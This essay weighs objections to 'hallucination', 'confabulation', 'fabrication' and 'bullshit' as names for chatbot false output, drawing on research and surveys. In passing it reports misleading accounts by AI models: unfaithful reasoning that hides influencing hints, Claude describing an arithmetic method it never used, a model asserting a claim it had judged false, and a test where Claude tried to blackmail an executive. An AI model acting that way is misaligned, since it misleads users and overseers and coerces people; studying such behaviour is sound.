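Critics make five main objections to "hallucination" and "fabrication". Two are that the words are inaccurate, because "hallucination" implies perception and "fabrication" implies an intention to deceive. Anyone can test these by comparing what the words mean with how language models work. The objections about stigma and blame are predictions about how the words affect readers, so testing them requires evidence about readers. The fifth objection, that "hallucination" makes a product fault sound like a quirk, is partly a claim about how models work and partly a prediction about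 readers.

### Does "hallucination" imply perception?

In 2023, Søren Østergaard, a medical professor at Aarhus University, and Kristoffer Nielbo, director of its Center for Humanities Computing, called "hallucination" an "imprecise metaphor" for false responses from AI. In medicine the word means a perception without a stimulus, and a chatbot perceives nothing. According to the center's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*, they wanted more specific labels that would help people understand how each error arises. Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu similarly wrote in Undark (2023) that a language model has neither sense impressions nor beliefs in the conventional sense.

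Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, went further and argued that the metaphor fails completely. They say a metaphor works if understanding something familiar helps people understand something new. They think "hallucination" fails partly because researchers disagree about what human hallucinations are and what causes them. They also argue that hallucinating requires conscious experience, which there is no evidence chatbots have. Their last objection is that hallucinations occur in perception, whereas a chatbot produces language, which cognitive scientists treat as a kind of action.

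The disagreement among researchers matters little, since people talk about computer memory even though psychologists still argue about human memory. The difference between perceiving and writing is a better argument, but it is weaker for the tasks that made the word popular. In translation and summarising, "hallucination" meant output that the source didn't support. The source is like the stimulus, and the unsupported output is like the perception. This analogy is loose, but it provides the link that Pantsar and Fabry say is missing. It breaks down when a user asks a question without supplying a source. ChatGPT's invention of *Dynamic Canonicity* is therefore less like a hallucination than an unfaithful translation is, if the translation has nothing to do with the original.

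The analogy is closer still for software that processes sound. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (2026) points out that speech recognition systems such as Whisper turn acoustic signals into text, which makes "hallucination" more fitting for their errors than for a chatbot's. A system that transcribes a sentence during a silence resembles a patient who hears a voice in an empty room, although the software doesn't hear in the human sense.

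So the objection is correct about experience, but few people who use the word mean it literally, as Pantsar and Fabry accept. The objection shows that "hallucination" is a metaphor that suits some tasks better than others, but it doesn't settle whether the metaphor misleads anyone.

### Does "fabrication" imply intent?

People who fabricate evidence usually mean to deceive someone, so "fabrication" could suggest that a chatbot also means to deceive. Yet Emsley (2023), in *ChatGPT*, an editorial in the journal *Schizophrenia*, preferred "fabrications and falsifications" to "hallucinations".

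Robin Emsley, who edits the journal, had asked ChatGPT for help with a study of brain changes during antipsychotic treatment. It suggested looking at the thalamus and gave five supporting references. The first was a real study that didn't focus on the thalamus, and he could not trace three of the other four. Their identification numbers led to unrelated articles. When he asked about research he knew well, including his own, some of the answers were plainly wrong. He then told ChatGPT to check one of the incorrect references. It apologised and gave a "corrected" version, but that and the next one were also wrong.

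Emsley took his terms from the US government's definition of research misconduct. Fabrication is making up data or results, while falsification is changing or omitting them so that the record of the research is inaccurate. The two terms fit the two problems he had found, invented papers and false accounts of real ones. He also cited a study of 115 references from ChatGPT, of which 47% were fabricated, 46% real but inaccurate, and 7% real and accurate. "Hallucination" doesn't distinguish an invented reference from an inaccurate one.

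He added that "confabulations" would be a better description, assuming no malicious intent, so he too seems to have thought that "fabrication" suggested intent. But the definition he relied on refers only to what happened to the data. Under US rules, whether the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly is a separate question. Similarly, "a fabricated citation" can mean simply that the cited paper doesn't exist. "ChatGPT fabricated a citation" sounds more like an accusation, because the software is the subject of the verb.

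This makes "fabrication" a reasonable name for invented content, but not for everything NIST calls confabulation. If a model names a minister who has since resigned, its answer is outdated rather than invented. The suggestion of intent is also sometimes appropriate. Claude Mythos 5.1 wrote that the moon landing was faked even though it had already identified that claim as false, and a word that implied no intent at all might be less accurate there.

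In his editorial, Emsley also treats ChatGPT as a person in ways that have little to do with either word. He describes it as cordial and eager, suspects it of "reluctance" to finish a reference list because of their earlier exchange, and compares it to a colleague who lies compulsively. A chatbot's apologies probably encourage such language more than the technical name for its errors does.

### Do medical words stigmatise patients?

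Østergaard and Nielbo also called "hallucination" a "highly stigmatizing metaphor". Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023), in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"*, shared their concern and preferred "AI misinformation". Joseph Thornton, a psychiatrist, had already criticised the word in a letter to *JAMA Internal Medicine*. The doctors who debated the word there leaned towards abandoning it, according to AuntMinnie's news report on the letters, *Does ChatGPT really 'hallucinate'?*

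The worry is that people who constantly read that machines are unreliable because they "hallucinate" may think worse of patients who do. Hallucinations can be a symptom of schizophrenia, Parkinson's disease or Alzheimer's disease, but Pantsar and Fabry note that people without these illnesses have them too, for example after a bereavement. Someone who knows the word mainly from stories about AI inventing court cases might not realise this.

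This objection is about whether the metaphor harms patients, and arguments about how well it describes chatbots can't settle that. The relevant evidence would be a comparison of attitudes to patients between people who had read about AI "hallucinations" and people who hadn't. The objection would also apply to "confabulation", a symptom of brain injury and dementia, if enough of the public knew the medical meaning.

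Hatem and colleagues warn that the word can stigmatise AI systems as well. This is an odd concern to combine with criticism of anthropomorphism, because it likens a product's bad reputation to prejudice against a person. People have good reason to distrust a chatbot that often invents references.

### Does the metaphor shift the blame?

Tshilidzi Marwala argues in *The Concern Around Saying AI 'Hallucinates'* (United Nations University, August 2025) that the word "lets developers and companies off the hook". Saying that a model hallucinated makes the fault seem to lie with the model rather than with the people who chose its training data or released it without adequate checks. Three philosophers made a similar case in *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* (Scientific American, 2024).

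Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) applies the argument to law and policy. When a rule refers to an AI system's "decision", it can blur the difference between producing an output and deciding to act on it. People choose the data, objectives and thresholds, and decide where to use the result. Brookings also objects that "hallucinations" groups together problems with different causes, such as missing source material, unclear prompts and manipulated training data. A hospital could fix missing source material by supplying complete records, but manipulated training data may be the developer's responsibility.

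Air Canada tried to shift the blame to a chatbot on its website, which had told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. This was not the airline's policy. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but in February 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this defence and ordered the airline to pay damages. The case shows that describing software as an agent needn't reduce a company's legal responsibility, but it leaves open how customers or legislators would assign blame after reading that a chatbot had "hallucinated" a policy.

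Replacing the noun wouldn't necessarily help, either. "The chatbot made an error" leaves out Air Canada just as "the chatbot hallucinated" does. Both "Air Canada gave a customer false information through its chatbot" and "Air Canada's chatbot hallucinated a refund policy" include the company. For legislation, Brookings proposes naming the responsible organisations. For instance, instead of stating that "AI verifies identity", a rule could specify which contractor runs the face-matching software and who developed it. Writers could do this whatever they call the errors.

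### Does it make a fault sound like a quirk?

Mary Shaw, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has called the fashion for describing AI errors as hallucinations "appalling". She says it anthropomorphizes the software and presents errors as "idiosyncratic quirks" even when the output is objectively incorrect. Marwala likewise complains that companies can present a predictable failure as an almost charming human trait.

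Part of this objection concerns how models work. A hallucination is a departure from normal perception, so the word may suggest that a model normally perceives the truth and occasionally malfunctions. In Northeastern University's *What are AI chatbots actually doing when they 'hallucinate'?*, the AI researcher Usama Fayyad says that the word attributes "a default mode of operating rationally" to the model, along with intent, consciousness and understanding. He compares chatbots' errors to errors in economic forecasts, which people expect and allow for. Research on what causes these errors mostly supports him, since the same process produces true and false answers.

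Shaw treats unreliable output as an engineering problem rather than an oddity of AI. In *tl;dr*, Kang and Shaw (2024) argue that software engineers already use many components they can't fully inspect, and that generative AI may finally force them to rethink what they mean by correctness.

The rest of the objection is that readers will take the errors less seriously, but there are reasons to doubt this. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) describes an earlier use of "hallucination" for language software in which the word conveyed a serious weakness. That earlier writer thought it might be better "if the system produced no analysis at all". Hallucinating is also alarming in ordinary life, and "error" may well sound milder than "hallucination".

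This prediction also fits badly with the one about stigma. If "hallucination" makes chatbots' errors sound charming, it is hard to see how it would make patients seem dangerous or unreliable. The word could have one effect on some readers and the other effect on others, or it could have neither.

### The wider case against human terms

Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, object not only to the names for errors but also to statements that a chatbot "answers" questions, "makes up" facts or makes "mistakes". They trace their argument to the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who in 1976 criticised what he called "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND assumes what they need to prove. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince people that it carried out some part of understanding.

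Bender and Inie apply the same reasoning to words for failure. Saying that a system "ignored" an instruction implies that it could have paid attention. By the same logic, "hallucinated" implies that it could have perceived correctly.

In *De-anthropomorphizing "AI"*, a paper in the journal *First Monday*, Inie, Zukerman and Bender (2026) classify such language in scientific papers, news articles and company blog posts. The table gives their eight categories, with examples from Glessmer's *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026)*, a blog post about the paper:

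| Category | Example | Suggested change |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Image recognition | Image labelling |
| Products of thinking | The model shows bias | The model reflects bias |
| Emotion | The model struggles | Avoid such words |
| Communication | Answer | Output |
| Agency | ChatGPT assisted students | The students used ChatGPT |
| Human roles | Tutor, assistant | Describe a tool that people use |
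| Names and pronouns | Who's right? | Is the machine output correct? |
| Biology | The model consumes data | Data is used in setting model weights |

According to Glessmer, the paper warns of four risks. People may trust a system with tasks it wasn't designed for, such as giving ethical advice. They may assume a system that writes well is also good at something unrelated, such as medicine. It may become unclear who is responsible for bad advice, and some groups may be more vulnerable than others. All four are predictions about how anthropomorphic language as a whole affects people, so evidence about a word like "assistant" wouldn't necessarily apply to "hallucination".

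Some of the suggested changes are clear improvements. "The students used ChatGPT" is shorter than many academic alternatives and accurate about who did what. But removing a human metaphor doesn't always make it clearer who is responsible. "Data is used in setting model weights" leaves out who used the data, which may matter a great deal to an author whose books a company copied.

### How researchers write about models

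Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, argue that human comparisons also narrow what researchers try. To find out how common such comparisons are, they adapted a measure called AnthroScore. The software finds a sentence about a model or system, hides the words that refer to it, and asks a small language model, RoBERTa, how likely various pronouns are to fill the gap. The score is

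*A* = log(*P*(he or she) / *P*(it))

Suppose that for the sentence "The model hallucinates citations", RoBERTa gives "he" and "she" a combined probability of 30% and "it" a probability of 15%. The ratio is 2, so the score is positive. Ibrahim and Cheng counted a paper's abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one sentence had a positive score.

They applied this to 158,847 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024. The share of anthropomorphic abstracts rose from 34% to 40% overall, and from just over 40% to 48% among papers on large language models. The exact levels are doubtful, because the scale on their graph of the same trend only runs from 12% to 30%. In a separate collection of 41,836 abstracts on language processing, the share rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. Papers on interpretability, ethics and dialogue had the highest shares, while those on older topics such as syntax had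 some of the lowest.

The verbs most typical of high-scoring sentences included "hallucinate", "understand", "teach" and "mislead", but also "achieve", "require" and "train", which hardly imply that software is human. The yes-or-no rule also makes the result depend on how many sentences in an abstract mention a model. If each such sentence has a 10% chance of a positive score, an abstract with three has a 27% chance of counting as anthropomorphic, and one with five has a 41% chance. The share could therefore rise simply because researchers wrote more about models in each abstract.

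Ibrahim and Cheng care more about the assumptions behind the words. They discuss five: that human-like methods are best for training models, that models need to reason about human values to be safe, that tests designed for people suit models, that human-like behaviour deserves human-like judgements, and that using a chatbot resembles talking to a person. They describe alternatives to each. For example, developers usually divide text into words and parts of words, which seems natural to people, but a model that reads raw bytes may cope better with spelling errors.

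Ibrahim and Cheng place the term "hallucination" under the assumption about human-like judgements. They argue that it obscures the behaviour's origin in next-token prediction, and that readers apply it according to whether an output is useful, not whether it is correct. The second claim conflicts with most of the definitions researchers use, which depend on truth or on agreement with a source. Their argument is more persuasive for creative writing, where invented content can be valuable and calling it an error could lead developers to remove something users want.

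Ibrahim and Cheng's examples show that approaches not modeled on humans can work, but not that human terms caused researchers to neglect them. The word "hallucination" hasn't prevented research into mechanisms. Kalai and his colleagues used it in the titles of two papers that explain false statements with statistics, and neither explanation depends on perception or consciousness. Ibrahim and Cheng don't want to abolish anthropomorphic thinking, which they credit with helping to inspire important techniques, including chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps.

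### Can a technical meaning replace the medical one?

Defenders of "hallucination" can reply that technical terms often lose their original associations. Nobody thinks a computer virus is alive or that computer memory involves reminiscing. Brookings accepts that "agent", "memory" and "machine learning" have legitimate technical meanings. "Hallucination" has had plenty of time to acquire one too. Prospect's *Why I am glad artificial intelligence "hallucinates"* traces the word's path into AI to the modelling of biological neurons in the 1970s, and the Cambridge Dictionary added the AI sense to its entry in 2023.

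A dictionary entry shows that many people use a word in a certain sense, but not what else the word brings to mind. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* argues that a word's technical definition does not excuse companies for using it where ordinary readers are virtually certain to take it in a human sense. Pantsar and Fabry add that chatbots differ from earlier machines. Most people understand that a thermostat has no desires, even if they speak as though it did, but they may be less sure about software that converses and apologises.

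The reply is therefore convincing for research papers that define the term but less convincing for headlines. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work suggesting that phrases like "the model's reasoning" have led even experts to overestimate what systems can do.

Another defence is that the word is too well established to replace. Researchers would have to search under both the old and new names, and readers would have to learn that the two meant the same thing. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 acknowledged in a footnote that "hallucinations" might give people an incorrect picture of how the model learns, but used the word anyway. Pantsar and Fabry suspect a commercial motive, though convenience would also explain the choice. Bender and Inie respond to the defence that a phrase that seems strange now can become normal if enough writers keep using it, because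 people learn usage from one another. That is true, but the same process could also have made "hallucination" seem like an ordinary technical term.

### Can mental words describe real structure?

A mental word can also describe what a system does without implying that it is conscious. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called one version of this the intentional stance: predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. The prediction can succeed whether or not the system has them. The MASK benchmark similarly defines belief in terms of behaviour. Pantsar and Fabry accept that this approach can be useful, but think it confuses people about chatbots' factual errors.

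Avoiding mental words can also cause confusion. In their 2024 article, the three philosophers saw little reason to think that a chatbot's outputs were connected to "any kind of internal representation at all". Fayyad describes chatbots as "glorified auto-complete" that cannot tell a correct sequence from an error, and Marwala writes that they lack an inherent mechanism for saying "I don't know". Research on models' internal workings contradicts these descriptions, at least for some models. The default refusal that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a mechanism for saying "I don't know", and some other models have internal signals that partly separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

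"The model recognised the name but knew nothing else about the person" briefly describes one way Claude produces a false answer. A researcher could avoid the mental words by writing that a feature associated with familiar names suppressed a refusal when the training data held too little about the person. This version keeps the explanation, which the term "auto-complete" omits. But the shorter sentence is easier for most readers to understand, and researchers can test it, as Anthropic did with the name Michael Batkin.

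These findings justify "know" and "recognise" more than "hallucinate", because they concern stored information and the decision to answer rather than anything like a false perception.

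## Is "confabulation" a better word, or is another one?

NIST never explained why it chose "confabulation", but doctors had been recommending the word since at least 2023. Some of their arguments are good for invented facts and citations but weaker for the other things NIST includes under the term.

### The case for "confabulation"

In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) accept that "hallucination" is the more familiar and evocative word but share the objection that it implies perception. In their view, a language model is "making things up". They describe confabulations as mistaken reconstructions that are shaped by existing knowledge, expectations and context, and that the speaker doesn't recognise as wrong. This fits ChatGPT's answer about Harold Coward fairly well, because Coward was a scholar of religion and *Dynamic Canonicity: A Model for Biblical and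 Theological Interpretation* sounds like a book such a scholar might write.

Joseph Thornton, the psychiatrist who criticised "hallucination" in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, made a similar point there. AuntMinnie quotes him as saying that confabulations are "usually logically generated semantic statements", and he gave references that don't exist as an example. He also thought "confabulation" would avoid stigmatising people who hallucinate. But he co-wrote another 2023 paper that preferred "AI misinformation", so he doesn't seem to have settled on one replacement.

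The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton likes the word "confabulation" because it compares models to people, whereas Smith and colleagues like it because it seems to assume less about a model's mind. Marcus's *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument* transcribes a talk in which Hinton said that confabulations "are exactly what people do". Hinton had already used the term in 1986 for false memories in neural networks, which he and his co-authors didn't regard as a defect. His argument is a reason against the word for anyone who wants to avoid comparing models to people.

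Smith and colleagues also claim that the randomness of models' output probably accounts for their confabulations. This can't be the whole explanation, because Mündler and colleagues still found many conflicting statements when they set the temperature to zero, and models repeat some errors every time.

Their comparison with the brain is weaker still. They suggest that a language model resembles a left hemisphere working without the right one, fluent but overconfident, and that a human who checks its output acts as the missing hemisphere. Several kinds of confabulation do involve damage to the right hemisphere, but these mostly concern perception, such as when patients deny that they are paralysed. The best evidence links false memories to the frontal lobes instead. A hospital should check a chatbot's summaries of patient records whether or not the comparison holds.

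*Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* also prefers "confabulation" for errors in text, but makes a more modest case for it. The paper argues that patients and models behave similarly, since both fill gaps with something coherent, but that the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different.

### Hirstein's six conditions

The philosopher William Hirstein has proposed a definition of confabulation that allows a stricter test of the analogy. Hirstein (2009), *Introduction*, lists its six conditions. The table applies them to ChatGPT's statement that Coward wrote *Dynamic Canonicity*.

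| Condition | Does ChatGPT meet it? |
|---|---|
| The speaker makes a claim | Yes, if text that reads as a claim is enough |
| The speaker believes it | Disputed |
| The thought is ill-grounded | Yes |
| The speaker doesn't know that it is ill-grounded | Disputed |
| The speaker should know | Depends on what counts as working properly |
| The speaker is confident | Yes, judging by the wording |

Hirstein counts pointing and drawing as claims, so the first condition is easy to meet. He doesn't require a claim to be false, so an answer that is right by luck can still be a confabulation.

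The belief condition has an odd result if only a consistent answer counts as a belief, as in the MASK benchmark. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, so by this test it had no belief about the date and wasn't confabulating in Hirstein's sense. A model that always wrongly names Urraca as the mother of Afonso II would meet the condition. Under the narrow definition in *Nature*, only the birthday answers would be confabulation.

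Whether an answer is ill-grounded depends on where it came from. An invented book title has no support in the training text, but the name of a minister who has since resigned had plenty of support when the text was written. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* describes a model that repeats an error from its training data as "simply misinformed" rather than confabulating.

Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, defines confabulated memories by their causal history rather than by falsity or poor grounding. A genuine memory depends on how the person represented the event earlier, so a different representation would have led to a different memory. A confabulation lacks this dependence. The outdated answer about the minister has it, because the model would have given another name if its training text had done so. The answer therefore isn't a confabulation on Bernecker's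 account, although NIST counts it as one. It isn't a genuine memory either, since he requires memories to be true.

The fourth condition is hard to apply because a model may have relevant information that it doesn't use. If the internal signals that partly separate answerable from unanswerable questions count as knowledge, a model may "know" that it is guessing while writing a confident answer. Claude Mythos 5.1's statement about the moon landing is a clearer case. The model had already identified the statement as false, so it wasn't confabulating by Hirstein's definition.

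"Should know" refers to how the brain ought to work. Hirstein thinks confabulation requires two failures. First, a system for memory or perception breaks down. Then the processes that check its output, mostly in the front of the brain, fail to reject the faulty result. Patients with only the first kind of damage admit they can't remember.

This two-stage account fits some chatbot errors well. When Claude 3.5 Haiku recognises a person's name and invents something about them, it lacks the information and its default refusal has failed to stop it from answering. The refusal was supposed to work, so it makes some sense to say that Claude should have declined. It makes less sense to say this of a base model, which has not been trained to decline questions.

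### Does the word still treat a model as a person?

Smith and colleagues say they don't mean to anthropomorphize language models, and they list as an advantage of "confabulation" that it doesn't imply consciousness. Teva Brender, the doctor whose article Thornton had criticised, agreed that "hallucination" should go, but replied that defining confabulation as false memory "without the intention of deceit" brings in goals and aims, and so "arguably anthropomorphizes or at least animates AI".

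That part of Brender's argument is weak. Saying that a thermostat has no intention to deceive doesn't suggest that it could have one. The other parts of the definition are a bigger problem, because the medical term involves memory and Hirstein's version adds belief, knowledge and confidence. "Confabulation" avoids suggesting that a model perceives things, but it can suggest that the model has several other mental states.

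*Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024), for example, studies prompts that tell a model to use a section of examples that doesn't exist. It compares the results to provoked confabulation in patients and says that models "may honestly believe" the section is there. The researchers might have written this whatever they called the behaviour, but the word "confabulation" evidently didn't discourage them from attributing belief to a model.

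An essay on Globeistan makes a different objection, that in medicine both "hallucination" and "confabulation" refer to the results of a malfunction. A model that invents an unrecorded lunch may be working exactly as it was trained to. But this objection is stronger for confabulation in patients with brain damage than for confabulation in general. Healthy people also report false memories, particularly when pressed for an answer after admitting they don't remember, and Hirstein thinks the term should cover these cases too.

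### Does it fit NIST's other two kinds?

The usual argument for "confabulation" assumes that the model has understood the prompt and then filled a gap in its knowledge. The psychologist Stephen Benning explicitly writes in *"Confabulating" instead of "hallucinating" in ChatGPT and generative AI errors?* that none of these errors "result from a misperception of the user's prompt". But NIST's definition includes outputs that diverge from the prompt. A model that changes Hill to Lucas in a summary has no gap to fill. An illusion seems closer, if a medical comparison is useful at all.

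Medicine has one partial parallel to a summary that adds a squirrel to a sentence about a dog. Bernecker cites a classification of confabulations that includes "intrusions", distortions that occur when someone tries to recall the details of a story during a memory test. The parallel is only partial because the model still has the sentence, while the person taking the test no longer has the story in front of them. There is no obvious medical parallel to a summary that is twice the requested length.

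Self-contradiction fits somewhat better. In the same classification, two kinds of confabulation are patently false, bizarre and self-contradictory: fantastic ones, which have no basis in reality, and the spontaneous ones that patients act on. Intrusions and passing false remarks in conversation can be coherent. So a confabulating patient may contradict himself, but that isn't what makes his account a confabulation. Henry, for example, adopted imaginary children to keep his story consistent.

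### When a model explains its own answer

The closest parallel to confabulation may be a model's false account of how it reached an answer. Surgeons used to treat some patients with severe epilepsy by cutting the connection between the two halves of the brain. If experimenters show a command only to the right hemisphere, such a patient may obey it with the left hand. The patient then makes up a reason, because the left hemisphere, which controls speech, never received the command. In another case Hirstein describes, doctors made a patient's arm move by stimulating her brain, and she said she had felt like stretching it.

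People with healthy brains do this too. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who reviewed evidence that people give plausible reasons for their choices that don't match what influenced them. The 2026 paper suggests that language models show a "structural analog" of this, because a model asked for an explanation produces probable text without access to the causes it describes.

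Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions from 13 sets of reasoning tasks and asked them to reason in writing before answering. Some prompts contained a bias, such as a remark that the user thought the answer was A, or worked examples in which the right answer was always A. These biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

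Later models trained to reason at length did better, but still poorly. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers added hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

Reasoning that leaves out a hint that influenced the answer isn't necessarily confabulation. If it contains only true statements about the question, it is just incomplete. It becomes confabulation if it includes an invented justification or a false claim that the answer relied only on the facts.

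Anthropic's 2025 research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku works internally contains a clearer example. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out that the last digit must be 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method children learn at school, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing the sums. The answer was right, but the explanation described a valid method that the model had not used. This fits NIST's phrase "confabulated logic" very well.

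However, models are sometimes right about themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the internal pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, into a running model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. The concept didn't appear in the conversation, so the model couldn't have identified it just by reading the text.

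In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write it. Normally the model said it was an accident. But if he had also inserted the internal pattern for "bread" at an earlier point, the model tended to say it had meant to write the word and make up a reason. This closely resembles the case of the woman whose arm moved, although the model's answer at least drew on something about its earlier internal state.

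These experiments used older models, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. They do suggest that a model's explanation of its own answer can be a confabulation even when the answer is correct, and that fact-checking the answer won't reveal the confabulation.

### Confabulation as storytelling

Some researchers like the word because it has a positive side. In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) define it as an impulse to turn the available information into a self-consistent story, inventing plausible details where necessary. They argue that people use stories to communicate and make sense of events, so removing this tendency from models could remove something valuable.

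To test whether false responses really are more like stories, they trained a classifier on Reddit posts that experts had labelled as stories or not. The probability it gives to "story" is a text's narrativity score. They then scored responses from three collections of dialogue:

| Collection | Who wrote the hallucinated responses | Hallucinated | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
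| BEGIN | People and older language models | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 |

Hallucinated responses were more story-like on average in all three collections, but this is limited evidence about chatbots. People wrote the responses in FaithDial, so the gap there shows that human additions are more story-like. In HaluEval, the only collection where a chatbot wrote all the false responses, the gap is just 0.017, and the most story-like quarter of truthful responses starts at a slightly higher score than the same quarter of false ones.

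Sui and colleagues also fitted a regression to 43,842 responses. According to its coefficients, raising the narrativity score from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the probability that a response is at least partly hallucinated from about 66% to 68%. More story-like text was also more coherent, but narrativity barely helped to predict coherence (a pseudo-R² of 0.004, where 0 means no help).

They haven't shown that readers benefit, but say they plan to test this with people. Some of the benefits they describe could also be dangers. They cite research suggesting that stories persuade people better than structured arguments, which is useful if the content is true. If it is false, a persuasive story is more likely to mislead people, which is NIST's main worry.

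Their definition also fits badly with NIST's. They define confabulation as aiming at self-consistency, so a self-contradictory answer would be a failed confabulation, whereas NIST counts the contradiction itself as a confabulation.

### "Bullshit"

In *ChatGPT Isn't 'Hallucinating.' It's Bullshitting* (2023), Bergstrom and Ogbunu wanted a word that had nothing to do with medicine. Three philosophers, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, developed the idea in 2024 and summarised it for Scientific American. They take the term from Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, unlike a liar, who cares about the truth enough to hide it. A student who hasn't done the reading but wants to sound knowledgeable is bullshitting in this sense.

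The philosophers' argument doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT has intentions. If it has none, it can't intend to tell the truth. If it has some, they think its aim is to produce convincing, humanlike text, because its developers designed it to do that. Either way, they argue, it produces text with no concern for truth, and they call such text "soft bullshit." They reserve "hard bullshit" for speech that is also meant to mislead people about the speaker's aims. They think ChatGPT may produce this as well, by presenting itself as an ordinary conversational partner, but they admit that this claim depends on controversial views about minds.

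One consequence is that ChatGPT is bullshitting "even when it says true things", which makes "bullshit" a poor replacement for "confabulation". If every output is bullshit, a hospital can't use the word to distinguish a wrong summary of a patient's records from a right one, or to count how often a system fails. Some philosophers therefore prefer to define bullshit by flaws in the output. By that definition, a list of invented articles would be bullshit but a list of real ones wouldn't, and nobody would need to decide whether a model can care about anything.

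Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, disputes the claim that all language models must bullshit. She argues that models with appropriate guardrails needn't, and that the tendency varies between models depending on how they are made, just as it varies between people.

Later evidence mostly supports Fisher. Developers reward chatbots for correct answers as well as for sounding human, though often in ways that encourage guessing. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to answer the question about Michael Batkin when it could easily have invented a convincing career for him. Hicks, Humphries and Slater could reply that a good bullshitter is often accurate, and that declining doesn't show that Claude cares about the truth. But if a system reliably answered when it had the information and declined when it didn't, calling it indifferent to truth would no longer help predict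 its behavior.

The philosophers also think that calling a chatbot a "bullshit machine" reduces the risk that people will see it as human. That isn't obvious, since bullshitting is something people do, and the term sounds more like a judgement of character than "error" does.

### Neutral words

Pantsar and Fabry argue that chatbots don't hallucinate, confabulate or bullshit, even metaphorically, because their mistakes shouldn't be explained by analogy with the human mind. This seems too sweeping when a chatbot gives a false explanation of its own behavior, since comparing it with split-brain patients at least helps researchers decide what to test. Their view is more persuasive for an error such as writing "Lucas" for "Hill", which none of the three words helps explain.

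Some writers have proposed "mirage". A mirage results from ordinary physics, not a malfunction in the air or the viewer's mind, and supporters of the term want to present false output as a similarly predictable result of training data and software. But people see mirages, so the word still implies perception. It also implies that anyone in the same place would see the same thing, which fits a repeated error better than one that varies, such as a birthday that changes with every attempt.

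"Factual error" is the clearest of the neutral terms and needs no explanation. It covers false content whether or not it is stated confidently, so it includes a wrong answer like "It may have been Urraca, but I'm not sure." It leaves out answers that are true but unfaithful to their source, such as "Paris" when the document says the 2024 Olympics were held on Mars. It also doesn't distinguish citing a book that never existed from naming a minister who resigned in September, although preventing the first error requires checking that the source exists and preventing the second requires newer information.

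Bender and Inie, who object even to saying that a chatbot makes "mistakes", later suggested "undesirable output". This attributes nothing to the software, but it covers far too much. Instructions for making a weapon, insults and leaked addresses are all undesirable, and NIST lists these under other risks. What counts as undesirable also depends on who is judging, since someone using a chatbot to write fake reviews wants them to be false.

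Naming the specific failure is the most precise option, as in "the model cited a paper that doesn't exist" or "the summary gives the wrong name". A developer can act on either description without deciding what a model believes. NIST still needed a single heading for its list of risks, and no short word describes all three kinds of output well. "Confabulation" works for invented facts, citations and explanations, but "unfaithful to the source" and "self-contradictory" are clearer names for the other two.

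## Does the wording change what people think of AI?

Some objections to human terms, such as that they shift blame and encourage misplaced trust, are predictions about readers that experiments can test. In his United Nations University article, Marwala also predicts that "hallucination" makes people think of AI as a flawed, human-like mind, which fuels both hype and fear.

Three experiments have tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. They found little effect on most opinions, but none compared different names for false output.

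### Matched texts

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough of the three studies. The researchers used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to recruit people in the United States with no computing background. After excluding anyone who did badly on a reading test, they had 815 participants.

Most participants read seven or eight pages of explanatory articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests products and films. Hou and colleagues had edited each set of articles into two versions with the same content. In the language model set, one version stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other stated that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

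A fifth group, of 97 people, read about the dangers of AI, including a test in which Claude tried to blackmail an executive. This group was included to check whether a single reading session could change opinions at all.

Everyone answered questions before and after reading. The effect of the human terms is the change in the group that read them minus the change in the group that read the plainer version. For example, the two language-model groups started with different average views of AI's effect on society, 2.20 and 1.84, where a higher score is more positive. Both averages rose by 0.13, so the estimated effect is zero, even though the first group was still more positive at the end.

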